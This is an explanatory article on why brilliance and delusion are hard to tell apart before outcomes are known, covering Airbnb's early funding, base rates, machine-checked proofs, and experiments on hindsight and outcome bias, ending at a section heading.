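# Judging Success in Hindsight: Why Brilliance and Delusion Are Hard to Tell Apart Before Outcomes Are Known

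## The problem of judging a novel bet in advance

Judging success in hindsight means assessing a person, idea or decision after the result is known. The subject belongs partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and partly to the psychology of judgment. The hardest cases involve people who hold an unusual idea with great confidence. Observers often cannot tell which of them are right and which are deceiving themselves until the result is known, but investors, research funders and employers have to choose before then.

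*Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2024) uses the home-rental company Airbnb to introduce the problem. In early 2009, Airbnb was a website for renting air mattresses on the floors of people's apartments. Paul Graham had backed it through Y Combinator, a program he co-founded that invests in very young companies. He urged Fred Wilson of the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures to invest, but Wilson declined.

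Graham and Wilson had much the same facts. Graham (2011), in *Subject: Airbnb*, published the emails they exchanged that January and February. Graham saw no reason the company could not grow as big as eBay. Wilson thought it could win the bed-and-breakfast trade but doubted it could take on hotels. Graham's early doubts had vanished when he met the founders, but Wilson met them on February 13 and came away unsure how big the business would get. Two junior people at Wilson's firm were enthusiastic, while the three "old guys", as Wilson called them, did not get it. Airbnb's revenue could not settle the question either. Graham (2020) recalls that the company earned $460 in fees in the first week of February, $897 in the second and $1,428 in the third, and that a few weeks earlier nobody could tell whether the numbers showed growth or chance. Two years later, when Airbnb was plainly on its way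 to a huge valuation, Wilson called the refusal a big mistake in *Airbnb* (2011), a post on his blog AVC.

### Basic terms

A judgment made before the outcome is known is *ex ante*, and one made afterward is *ex post*. Wilson's doubts about the hotel market in February 2009 were ex ante, while the judgment "big mistake" was ex post.

*Decision quality* is how good a choice was given what the decider could know at the time. Refusing an even-money bet that a die will land on six is a good decision, even if the die then lands on six. Whether Wilson decided badly therefore depends on what he could have known in February 2009, which we can't infer from Airbnb's later value alone.

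The *base rate* is the share of all comparable projects or people that succeed. *Black Swan Farming* (Graham, 2012) puts the combined value of Y Combinator's companies at around $10 billion, with Dropbox and Airbnb making up about three quarters of it. Nautilus' *The Marvelous Bad Ideas That Are Worth Billions* counts roughly 500 companies. If success means becoming one of those two, the base rate was about 0.4 percent. The same figures illustrate *skewed returns*, in which a few successes supply most of the total value.

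A *likelihood ratio* measures how much a sign should move an estimate. It is the number of times more common the sign is among projects that will succeed than among projects that will not. Airbnb, for instance, won a poll among the startups in its Y Combinator batch by a landslide, and Graham told Wilson that such polls had done "much better than random" in the past. Graham gave no numbers, so suppose that half of all future giants win their batch's poll and that 5 percent of other companies do. The likelihood ratio is then 10. The rule for combining it with the base rate is

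odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio.

With two giants among 500 companies, the odds that a given company becomes one are 2 to 498. A sign that multiplies those odds by 10 raises them to 20 to 498, or a probability of about 4 percent. Even with a sign that strong, Airbnb would have been very unlikely to become a giant.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. An investor who gives each of a hundred startups a 10 percent chance is well calibrated if about ten of them succeed. We cannot judge calibration from a single startup, or from forecasts without numbers, which include most of what Graham and Wilson wrote to each other.

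### Brilliance, delusion and results

*Brilliance* here means a well-reasoned belief that departs from common opinion. *Delusion*, in its everyday rather than clinical sense, means a confident belief that the holder's evidence does not support and that contrary evidence does not change. Both terms apply whether or not the belief turns out to be true.

Psychiatrists use "delusion" more narrowly, usually for unusual beliefs that appear alongside mental distress, but they face the same gap between a belief's grounds and its truth. The standard American diagnostic manual long defined delusions as false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) reports the objection that a delusion can be true, since a person can have the delusion of being a misunderstood genius and happen to be one. The belief is a delusion because it resists counterevidence. According to the manual's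 current edition, as quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, clinicians sometimes have difficulty distinguishing a delusion from a strongly held idea. Graham writes similarly about business that the most successful founders tend to work on ideas that few others realize are good, which is "not that far from a description of insanity" until results appear.

Soundness of reasoning and success can thus come apart, which gives four combinations.

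| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Fred Hoyle's work on how light elements fuse into heavy ones inside stars | Georgi Georgiev's 2003 attempt on the fifth Busy Beaver value |
| **Unsound reasoning** | The person with a delusion of genius who happens to be a genius | Linus Pauling's campaign for massive doses of vitamin C |

The examples of Hoyle and Pauling come from science writer John Horgan's Scientific American article *In Physics, Telling Cranks from Experts Ain't Easy*. Pauling, a great chemist, spent his last decades promoting vitamin C for everything from colds to cancer despite strong counterevidence. Hoyle could have filled two cells of the table, since he also tried to persuade Horgan that flu viruses came from outer space. The table's rows sort individual pieces of reasoning, so one person can appear in both.

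The Busy Beaver problem asks how many steps the longest-running Turing machine (a minimal model of a computer) of a given size takes before it stops, leaving aside machines that run forever. Georgiev's program failed to settle the question for machines with five internal states, leaving 43 of them undecided. Yet *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), which finally solved the problem, reports that an improved form of one of Georgiev's techniques handled more than 99.8 percent of the machines left after the simplest cases. Few people could have seen the technique's promise in 2003, because the program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code.

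After the fact, an observer can see which column a case belongs in. Identifying the row requires a record of the reasoning that someone else can follow, and most ventures leave nothing as revealing as the Graham and Wilson emails. People also remember successes more readily than failures. In *Timing Technology*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that every major success story overshadows a long list of predecessors who did the same thing and got unlucky. Anyone who collects famous visionaries will therefore find few examples for the upper right cell, however many people belong there.

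### Why novelty makes judgment harder

Forecasters do best when they can draw on many similar cases and quickly learn how their forecasts turned out. A novel project offers few similar cases, and people may disagree about which ones are similar. Graham compared Airbnb to eBay. Wilson compared it to Etsy, a marketplace where individuals sell directly to one another. An investor at Greylock, another venture firm, dismissed Airbnb after a pitch that made it sound like couchsurfing, and reconsidered only when one of its backers explained that it was about much more. Each comparison suggests a different base rate and a different limit on the company's size. Much of the dispute over Airbnb's chances was about what kind of business it was.

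Results also come slowly. Graham says that Y Combinator does not know for two years whether it has picked a big winner. It knows sooner how many companies in a batch raise money after presenting to investors, but he finds this number misleading because, in his experience, batches that do well at fundraising are, if anything, less likely to contain a big winner. His impression rests on about fifteen batches and a couple of very big winners, which are too few to establish a negative correlation but enough to show why an investor in this position learns little from year to year.

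Expertise helps less in judging a novel bet than it does elsewhere, because experts learned from older cases. Allen Brady proved the fourth Busy Beaver value in 1983 and knew the problem as well as anyone alive. In 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth, and Blanchard and colleagues quote the prediction at the start of their proof of that value. The right expertise can still be decisive. Airbnb did find a venture investor, Greg McAdoo of Sequoia, and Graham attributes this to the coincidence that McAdoo had spent much of the previous two years studying vacation rentals. But an outsider can't easily tell in advance which expert's experience will carry over.

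In business, an idea's value often depends on other people not yet believing in it. Gius, who finds that disagreement among judges predicts a startup's success, argues that widely shared opinions cannot give a company an advantage over its competitors. If everyone had seen the point of Airbnb in 2009, the hotel industry would probably have responded at once. Graham writes that if a good idea were obviously good, someone would already have done it. So informed people are normally skeptical of very valuable ideas, and their skepticism does not show a founder that the idea is bad.

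A founder learns little about whether an idea is good from the fact that people laugh at it. Paul Graham describes a diagram that the investor Peter Thiel drew, with one circle for ideas that seem bad and another for ideas that are good. The best startups lie where the circles overlap, but the vast majority of ideas that seem bad are bad. People laughed at Airbnb, but they laugh at ideas that fail at least as readily, so ridicule has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that an idea is good.

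### Claims that a machine can check

The problem nearly disappears when anyone can test a claim quickly and completely. The clearest examples now come from mathematics, where programs called proof assistants can check every logical step of a proof written in their language.

In 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys settled the fifth Busy Beaver value with a proof written for the proof assistant Coq. Very little is known about mxdys's background, according to ACM at Illinois' *Making Mathematics Open Source* (2025). The proof goes through 181,385,789 machines and establishes whether each one ever stops. Mxdys belonged to an online collaboration that had worked on the problem for two years, and its members had generally thought that running the whole enumeration inside a proof assistant would take too much computation. The release "positively shocked the community", Blanchard and colleagues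 write. Readers could accept the proof without deciding whether mxdys was a genius or a crank. If they trust Coq, they need only check that the theorem states the right thing, and the file containing the statement and its definitions is 121 lines long.

A larger case followed in November 2026, when the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. The base rate of success is very low, since people claim to have proved it every year and almost all of them are wrong (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, and volunteers certified it within about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists four checks: that the formal statement really is the Riemann Hypothesis, that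 the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. None of these checks concerns Alpöge himself. A false claim has almost no chance of passing all four, so the likelihood ratio is high enough to outweigh the low base rate.

The person submitting a proof need not understand it. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave ChatGPT a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and got back a proof. Lean accepted the proof, although Price said, "I don't even know what this problem is," a remark also quoted in heise online's *Creative solution*.

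Checking a proof by machine still requires some trust. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a procedure strict enough to use even when an author is actively trying to cheat, but someone must still check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Having a check available also doesn't mean that everyone uses it well. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, observes that cranks have begun using Lean to try to vindicate themselves and that their files often fail to compile. Rute also twice saw complete outsiders prove theorems close to his own field in unreadable papers, which mathematicians then had to referee by hand. Much of that work can now be done by machine, with the same test applied to cranks and to outsiders who are right.

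However, a proof assistant only checks finished proofs. No one could have used one in 2022 to predict whether two years of work on the Busy Beaver problem would succeed, so a funder asked to support that work would have been in much the same position as Wilson. Airbnb had no such check, and the only way to test the idea was to run the company.

### Two kinds of error

Someone choosing among novel bets can err by backing a failure or missing a success. When returns are skewed, an investor who backs a failure loses at most the stake, but one who misses a big success can forgo thousands of times that amount. Graham supposes that a big winner returns 10,000 times the investment. He calculates that for every such winner, an investor could back a thousand companies that return nothing and still finish ten times ahead.

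The two errors also differ in how easy they are to see. A dud stays on the books, with a date, a sum and the name of whoever approved it. A missed success usually leaves no trace, because a project may fail as a result of being rejected, and then nobody learns what it would have become. Graham thinks Airbnb might not have raised money at all without McAdoo, in which case Wilson's refusal would have looked like sound judgment, even to Wilson. When a rejected project does succeed elsewhere, the people who turned it down have little reason to publicize it. Graham remarks that venture capitalists miss good startups all the time but hardly ever discuss it in public until long afterward. An evaluator who learns only from visible mistakes will therefore learn mostly about duds, and is likely to grow more cautious than the returns justify.

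The misses that come to light are an unrepresentative sample. Airbnb's co-founder Brian Chesky later published rejection emails from 2008, and Adweek reprinted some of the reasons, including that the market did not seem large enough. Those emails are interesting only because Airbnb succeeded. Investors gave the same reason to thousands of companies that came to nothing, and they were right. Wilson keeps a memento of his own miss in his firm's conference room, a box of the novelty breakfast cereal that Airbnb's founders sold to keep the company alive. It reminds him to back great entrepreneurs regardless of what they are pitching. To test that rule, he would also need to count the impressive founders with odd ideas whom the firm turned down and who then failed, but he has no similar reminders of them.

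## Hindsight bias and the feeling that results were predictable

Anyone who reads the Airbnb emails today knows who was right, which makes Wilson's doubts look weaker than they did in February 2009. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see a known result as having been more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people rate a decision by how it turned out.

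### Fischhoff's experiments

To measure the effect, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 1975). One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in mountains that suited them, against commanders used to war on the plains. Other passages covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy patients.

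Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group of students read the passage alone. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had ended. Each of the four got a different ending, so three got a false one. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been in light of the passage. These are the average estimates for the Gurkha war among English-speaking students, with 20 in each group.

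| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the passages. The judged probability of the reported outcome rose in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and its odds roughly doubled.

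The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won gave 5.78 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11, and those told nothing gave it 4.28. Someone who looks back at a successful founder for early signs of success is in the same position as the students who thought the British had won.

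These results alone do not prove that anyone made a mistake, because an outcome can be evidence about how likely it was. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen four wars just like this one, two of them won by the Gurkhas. After learning of another Gurkha victory, the judge can reasonably put the chance of a Gurkha win above 50 percent. To separate this kind of learning from bias, an experimenter has to ask a question whose right answer does not depend on the outcome.

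In his second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to estimate its probability as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who had not been told. The bias in the first experiment was 10.8 points, and the difference was small enough to be chance. In a third experiment, 94 students faced much the same task as people who review someone else's decision. They guessed how other students, who had not known the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not.

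Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) tested memory. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how probable various events were, such as a meeting with Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they thought had not. Many events they had called extremely unlikely did take place, but they remembered giving almost none of them such low odds.

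Paul Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found a similar effect with scientific results. In one of their examples, researchers inject a virgin rat with blood from a rat that has just given birth and watch whether it behaves like a mother. People who learned how the first rat behaved were more confident that other rats would do the same than people who had only imagined that result. A reviewer may therefore find a result less surprising than if they had considered it as a prediction.

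### How large the effect is

*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) closely repeated Fischhoff's second experiment and the experiment on scientific results. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data. The first replication had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's public atlas of replications. The second had 608 participants and found an effect of 0.40, according to the atlas entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. FORRT also lists two failed replications of Fischhoff, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025). Both also examined depressive symptoms, and they may overlap, so it is unclear whether they are independent.

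Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004) and found an average effect of 0.39. If people's estimates follow a bell curve, this means about 65 percent of those who know a result think it was more probable than the average uninformed person does. Without bias, the figure would be 50 percent. In an earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (1991), Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a correlation of 0.17, which is about the same size, and judged it small.

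The typical effect is modest. Knowing a result rarely makes people think it was certain. In Fischhoff's first experiment, only 2.1 percent of the students who were told an outcome gave it a probability of 100 percent. But the error has a consistent direction, so averaging the opinions of many people who know the result will not remove it.

### Three components and how they arise

Suppose an investor gives a startup a 10 percent chance of success and turns it down, and the startup becomes a huge company. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes three errors the investor can make in looking back.

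- *Memory distortion* is misremembering the forecast. The investor recalls having said 30 percent.
- *Inevitability* is the belief that the result had to happen, given how things stood.
- *Foreseeability* is the belief that one could have predicted the result, or did.

A person can show one component of hindsight bias without the others. Graham and Wilson can correct any distorted memory of what they thought about Airbnb by looking up their emails, but someone who reads those emails can still feel that Airbnb's success was inevitable. Someone can also think that a hidden crack made a bridge certain to collapse without thinking that anyone could have known. Roese and Vohs cite experiments in which different causes affected different components, though they call the evidence sparse.

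Memory distortion begins when people cannot recall an old judgment and reconstruct it from what they know now, including the result. Learning the result also strengthens memories that fit it, while memories that do not fit stay inactive. In an experiment by Louie (2005), people learned that a company's stock had risen or fallen, and the thoughts they then had about the company mostly matched that result. Similarly, someone who knows that Airbnb succeeded may easily remember the founders selling cereal to keep the company running, but forget that for weeks nobody could tell whether revenue was growing.

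People then join the facts they remember into a causal story, and the more coherent the story, the more inevitable the result seems. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people looking ahead can see how many causes might lead to many different results, but looking back, they start from the one result that occurred and search for its causes. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backward from the exit, which hides the places where one could have got lost. A surprising result can produce an especially strong bias, but only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise.

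Hindsight bias also depends on how easily people can explain a result. In several experiments that Roese and Vohs review, participants gave either two or ten reasons for what had happened. Two reasons come to mind easily, and people who gave two showed more hindsight bias than people who gave ten. They seem to have taken the ease of explaining the result as a sign that it had been predictable. The effect disappeared when the experimenters led participants to attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

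Fischhoff also suggested a simpler mechanism that doesn't involve people constructing a story. They might start from 100 percent, because the event did happen, and then adjust downward too little. He preferred the idea that people absorb the result into everything else they know, because it better explains why they don't notice the change.

Motives also contribute to hindsight bias, mostly by affecting how foreseeable people think a result was. People like to see the world as orderly and to look competent. After a bad result, those who were in control tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. A founder and an onlooker with the same facts can therefore disagree about whether a failure was foreseeable.

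### Founders who remember lower odds

Most evidence of hindsight bias comes from laboratories, but Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, used data from a large American survey in which people were interviewed while trying to start a business and followed for years afterward. They studied 198 people who later gave up. Most had made a serious attempt, and 92 percent had put in their own money. During the attempt, they gave their business an average 77.3 percent chance of success. After quitting, they recalled having given it a 58.8 percent chance on average. The median fell from 80 percent to 50 percent.

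Individual recollections missed the original figure by an average of 30 points, some too high and some too low, so the group average understates the error. The correlation between stated and recalled odds was only 0.15, so someone who interviewed these founders after they quit would have learned very little about how confident each had been.

However, the two survey questions differed. The first asked how likely the business was to be operating in five years. The later one asked what the probability had been, when the person got involved, that it would become an operating business. Becoming an operating business is easier than still being one after five years, which should have pushed the recalled figure up, so the true bias may be larger than 18.5 points. But founders could also have read "what was the probability" as asking about the real odds rather than their past confidence, and an honest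 answer might then be lower. Some founders may also have grown more confident between getting involved and the first interview, so a lower recollection could be accurate. Founders who succeeded were not asked the recall question, so nobody knows whether they remember their odds as higher.

If much of the drop is real, it makes overconfidence hard to correct. A founder who says 80 percent before each of several ventures and fails every time has good reason to trust such estimates less, but that reason is weaker if the founder remembers saying 50 percent. Cassar and Craig found that previous experience starting businesses did not reduce hindsight bias, although education beyond college did. They also found that 86 percent of those who had quit expected better odds in another attempt and fewer than 2 percent expected worse. This doesn't prove that those who expected better odds were wrong, since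 people may learn something useful from a failed venture.

### Judging other people's decisions

Courts often have to judge what someone should have known before an accident. Under one American test for negligence, a precaution is required if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the probability of harm. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, designed a hypothetical case in which only the probability was in dispute. A city had to decide whether to pay $100,000 a year for someone to operate a drawbridge in winter to prevent a flood that would cause $1 million in damage. The operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

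Seventy-six Stanford students heard a case about whether a city should hire an operator to guard against flooding. Some acted as a planning committee before the decision, and only 24 percent of them chose to hire the operator. Others acted as jurors after the city had declined to hire one and a flood had struck in the first winter. The jurors heard almost identical testimony and were told to consider only what the city could have known at the time, yet 57 percent found the city liable for making the same choice as about three quarters of the planners.

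Among students who reached the same verdict, those judging before the flood and those judging after it gave similar probabilities, so some may have chosen a verdict first and then a probability on the side of 10 percent that supported it. The students decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. A trial also encourages people to assign blame more than a planning meeting does, so the setting may explain part of the gap.

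A flood is also evidence about the risk of floods. Suppose the planners think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 4 percent or 14 percent. Their overall estimate is 9 percent, so they should not hire the operator. A flood in the first winter is 3.5 times as likely if the risk is 14 percent, so after a flood they should consider that figure about 78 percent likely. Their overall estimate rises to almost 12 percent, and they should hire the operator for the next winter. Both decisions are right, but a juror who uses the 12 percent estimate to judge the first decision makes a mistake.

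Hindsight bias is harder to separate from fair inference outside the laboratory. The students in Fischhoff's third experiment knew exactly what information the others had, but an investor's critics usually don't know everything the investor saw. A bad result can therefore be fair evidence that the investor ignored a warning, though critics who know the result are also likely to overestimate how clear the warning was. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

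Company law largely avoids the problem through the *business judgment rule*. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Shareholders who sue over a decision that lost money must overcome that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. If they fail, the court will not consider whether the decision was wise, unless it had no rational purpose. In 2009, Delaware's Court of Chancery relied partly on this rule to dismiss claims that Citigroup's directors should have foreseen the bank's losses on subprime mortgages.

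Under the rule, courts examine how directors decided. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting with little preparation, even though the price was well above the shares' market price. Courts can check how long a board met and what it read more reliably than they can estimate afterward how likely its decision was to succeed. The drawback is that directors who prepare properly and then reason badly usually escape liability. Hindsight can also affect a court's judgment of whether the preparation was adequate.

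### Remedies

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of the field, concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has "no discernible effect". Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies in which rewarding people for unbiased answers and urging them to try harder also failed to reduce the bias. Expertise may not help either. The 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

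The remedy for hindsight bias with the best record is to explain how things could have turned out otherwise. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which physicians learned the correct diagnosis of a case. Those who had to give a reason for each of the competing diagnoses showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. Kamin and Rachlinski found little difference when a judge told jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. Of those jurors, 56 percent found the city liable, compared with 58 percent of jurors who heard no such advice. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the advice failed because the jurors didn't have to state any reasons.

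Asking people for too many reasons why an outcome could have been different can backfire. People who struggle to think of a tenth way a company could have failed may conclude that failure was never likely. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend asking for two or three alternatives at most.

Withholding the result from evaluators would remove the bias entirely, but this is hard to do. Legal scholars have proposed splitting a trial so that jurors judge the defendant's precautions before they learn what happened. But jurors can guess from the trial itself that there was an accident. An investment firm could more easily remove the names and results from old proposals and give them to a new reviewer, although this fails when the reviewer recognizes a famous company from its idea.

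Writing forecasts down corrects memory distortion, since the investor who said 10 percent can look up the number. It may do little for the other two components. *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, by Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, tested the common belief that preregistration protects scientists from seeing their findings as predictable. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports that, among 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences, those who had preregistered found their results just as expected as those who had not, with a correlation of −0.01. The researchers had chosen whether to preregister, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A preregistered plan also seldom gives a probability for each possible result, so we cannot infer from this study how well a numerical forecast would work.

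## Outcome bias and whether success can justify a decision

A written forecast can show what odds an investor gave a startup, but critics may accept those odds and still call the decision bad because the startup failed. This is *outcome bias*. Unlike hindsight bias, it can change how people judge a decision even when they all agree on the odds and on what the decision-maker knew.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a medical case that shows the difference between hindsight bias and outcome bias. A 55-year-old man has chest pain from a heart condition and has had to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead, and the man dies. Someone who now thinks the risk must have been more like 20 percent is showing hindsight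 bias. Outcome bias would be to accept the 8 percent figure but condemn a decision one would have approved if the man had lived.

On the stated figures, the operation is a good bet for many patients, and the man's death does not change those figures. Without the operation, he could expect ten more years in pain. Even if the higher life expectancy applies only to survivors, a 92 percent chance of 15 more years is an average of 13.8 years. Baron and Hershey chose an 8 percent risk of death because a pilot study suggested that people would find the decision difficult.

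Outcome bias could still be just a result of hindsight bias, if people condemned a decision only because its bad outcome seemed likely in hindsight. Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?* In one of their studies, 121 people read about a social worker who did not report the parents of a child with a broken arm. Participants rated that decision differently depending on whether the parents turned out to be abusive, but their estimates of how likely abuse had been did not explain the difference.

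### Medical decisions and gambles

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments with students. For the first four, the gap in the table is the average rating after good outcomes minus the average rating after bad ones.

| Experiment | Students | What they judged | Effect of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | Gap of 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | Gaps of 3.5 to 5.0 |
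| 3 | 40 | Choices between gambles, from −30 to 30 | Gap of 9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | Physicians' decisions, from −30 to 30, and their future competence, from 0 to 100 | Gaps of 2.9 and 3.4 |
| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose for them again | After wins, 18 became more willing and 1 less. After losses, 5 became more willing and 20 less. |

In the first experiment, a rating of 1 meant that the decision was correct but the opposite would also have been reasonable, and 0 meant that the two were equally good. Baron and Hershey reminded the students to rate the quality of the thinking. The physician's decision to do the heart operation averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The true effect was probably larger, because each student rated both versions, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it.

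The third experiment left almost no doubt about the odds. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. Students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also judged the safe choice by what he had missed, rating it 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. An investor who turns down a startup is in the same position as the man who took the $200, so people who accept every estimate Fred Wilson made about Airbnb in 2009 may still think worse of his refusal because the company succeeded.

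In the fourth experiment, students predicted how competent each physician would be as a decision maker in the future, knowing that other staff carried out the operations. Baron and Hershey counted only students who said that the outcome should not affect their predictions, but these students still rated physicians 3.4 points lower after bad outcomes. The effect is small, but it bears on whom to trust next time, the judgment that funders most need to get right.

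In the fifth experiment, some of the students who lost had made better decisions than those who won. Participants imagined having another student as a partner, who drew cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and a "mystery deck" had an unknown mix. In one version, the partner drew from the mystery deck, put the card back and then switched to the ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red cards than black, but staying makes more sense after a red card. Yet of the 29 participants whose partner won both draws, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 whose partner lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

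Baron and Hershey suggest three causes of outcome bias. People may apply a generally useful rule, that bad results come from bad decisions, to cases where it does not hold. A bad result may also draw attention to the arguments against a decision, as when a death on the operating table makes the risk of surgery hard to ignore. The evidence for this is mixed. In the second experiment, students gave more weight to arguments that fitted the outcome when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had. Finally, people may treat luck as a personal trait. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

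Many participants did not notice that outcomes were affecting their ratings. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still gave ratings that followed the outcomes. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes entirely, yet each had rated the successes higher on average.

### A larger replication

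The first experiment had only 20 students, too few to measure the size of the effect precisely. In the preregistered study *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could copy an earlier rating. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations.

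These effects are two to three times as large as the average effect in research on hindsight bias, but they come from a single scenario. Participants also had to state correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate the decision, which may have made the outcome seem more important. The case in which the patient decides is probably the cleaner measure of outcome bias, because some participants objected that a physician should not make such a choice for a patient. Twenty-nine people raised such ethical concerns when the physician's decision ended in failure, and 16 did so when it ended in success.

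Baron and Hershey's students mostly thought that outcomes should not count, but most of the people in the replication thought they should. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), the average answer was above 4 in every group. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and their ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations depending on the outcome, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.

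Participants answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their ratings. But if most of them meant what they said, their ratings were consistent with their principles. In ordinary speech, a "bad decision" can mean one that led to something bad, and a person who uses the phrase that way isn't judging the quality of the thinking. To call the effect a bias, psychologists therefore need to show that outcomes should not affect how people rate decisions, as well as that they do.

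### Basketball coaches after close games

Professional coaches judge their own decisions, with their jobs at stake. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) examines how coaches in the National Basketball Association (NBA) changed their strategy after wins and losses. A heavy defeat is good evidence that something is wrong with a team, but a one-point defeat is hardly stronger evidence of that than a one-point win. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price reports that teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had nearly identical records in the five games before and the five games after.

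Coaches nevertheless reacted to whether they had narrowly won or lost. Across more than 20,000 games, they were 17 percent more likely to change the starting lineup after a close loss than after a close win, according to Price. *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, a release from the economists' university, BYU, gives a larger difference, with coaches changing the lineup after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. The release also reports that these hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

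The economists found that coaches reacted similarly to the opponent's luck. Free throws are unguarded, so a coach has almost no control over how many the other team makes. When opponents made 80 percent of their free throws instead of 70 percent, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the lineup for the next game. The effect is tiny, but a coach who separated luck from strategy would not show it. A later study, *Replication* (2023), confirmed the pattern after narrow results in the NBA and also found it in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, although in some cases it has weakened over time.

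After a defeat, a coach may think the strategy was sound but still change the lineup because the team's owner wants to see a response. In that case the coach is reacting sensibly to the owner's outcome bias. Fund managers face the same pressure from their investors.

### When a result is fair evidence

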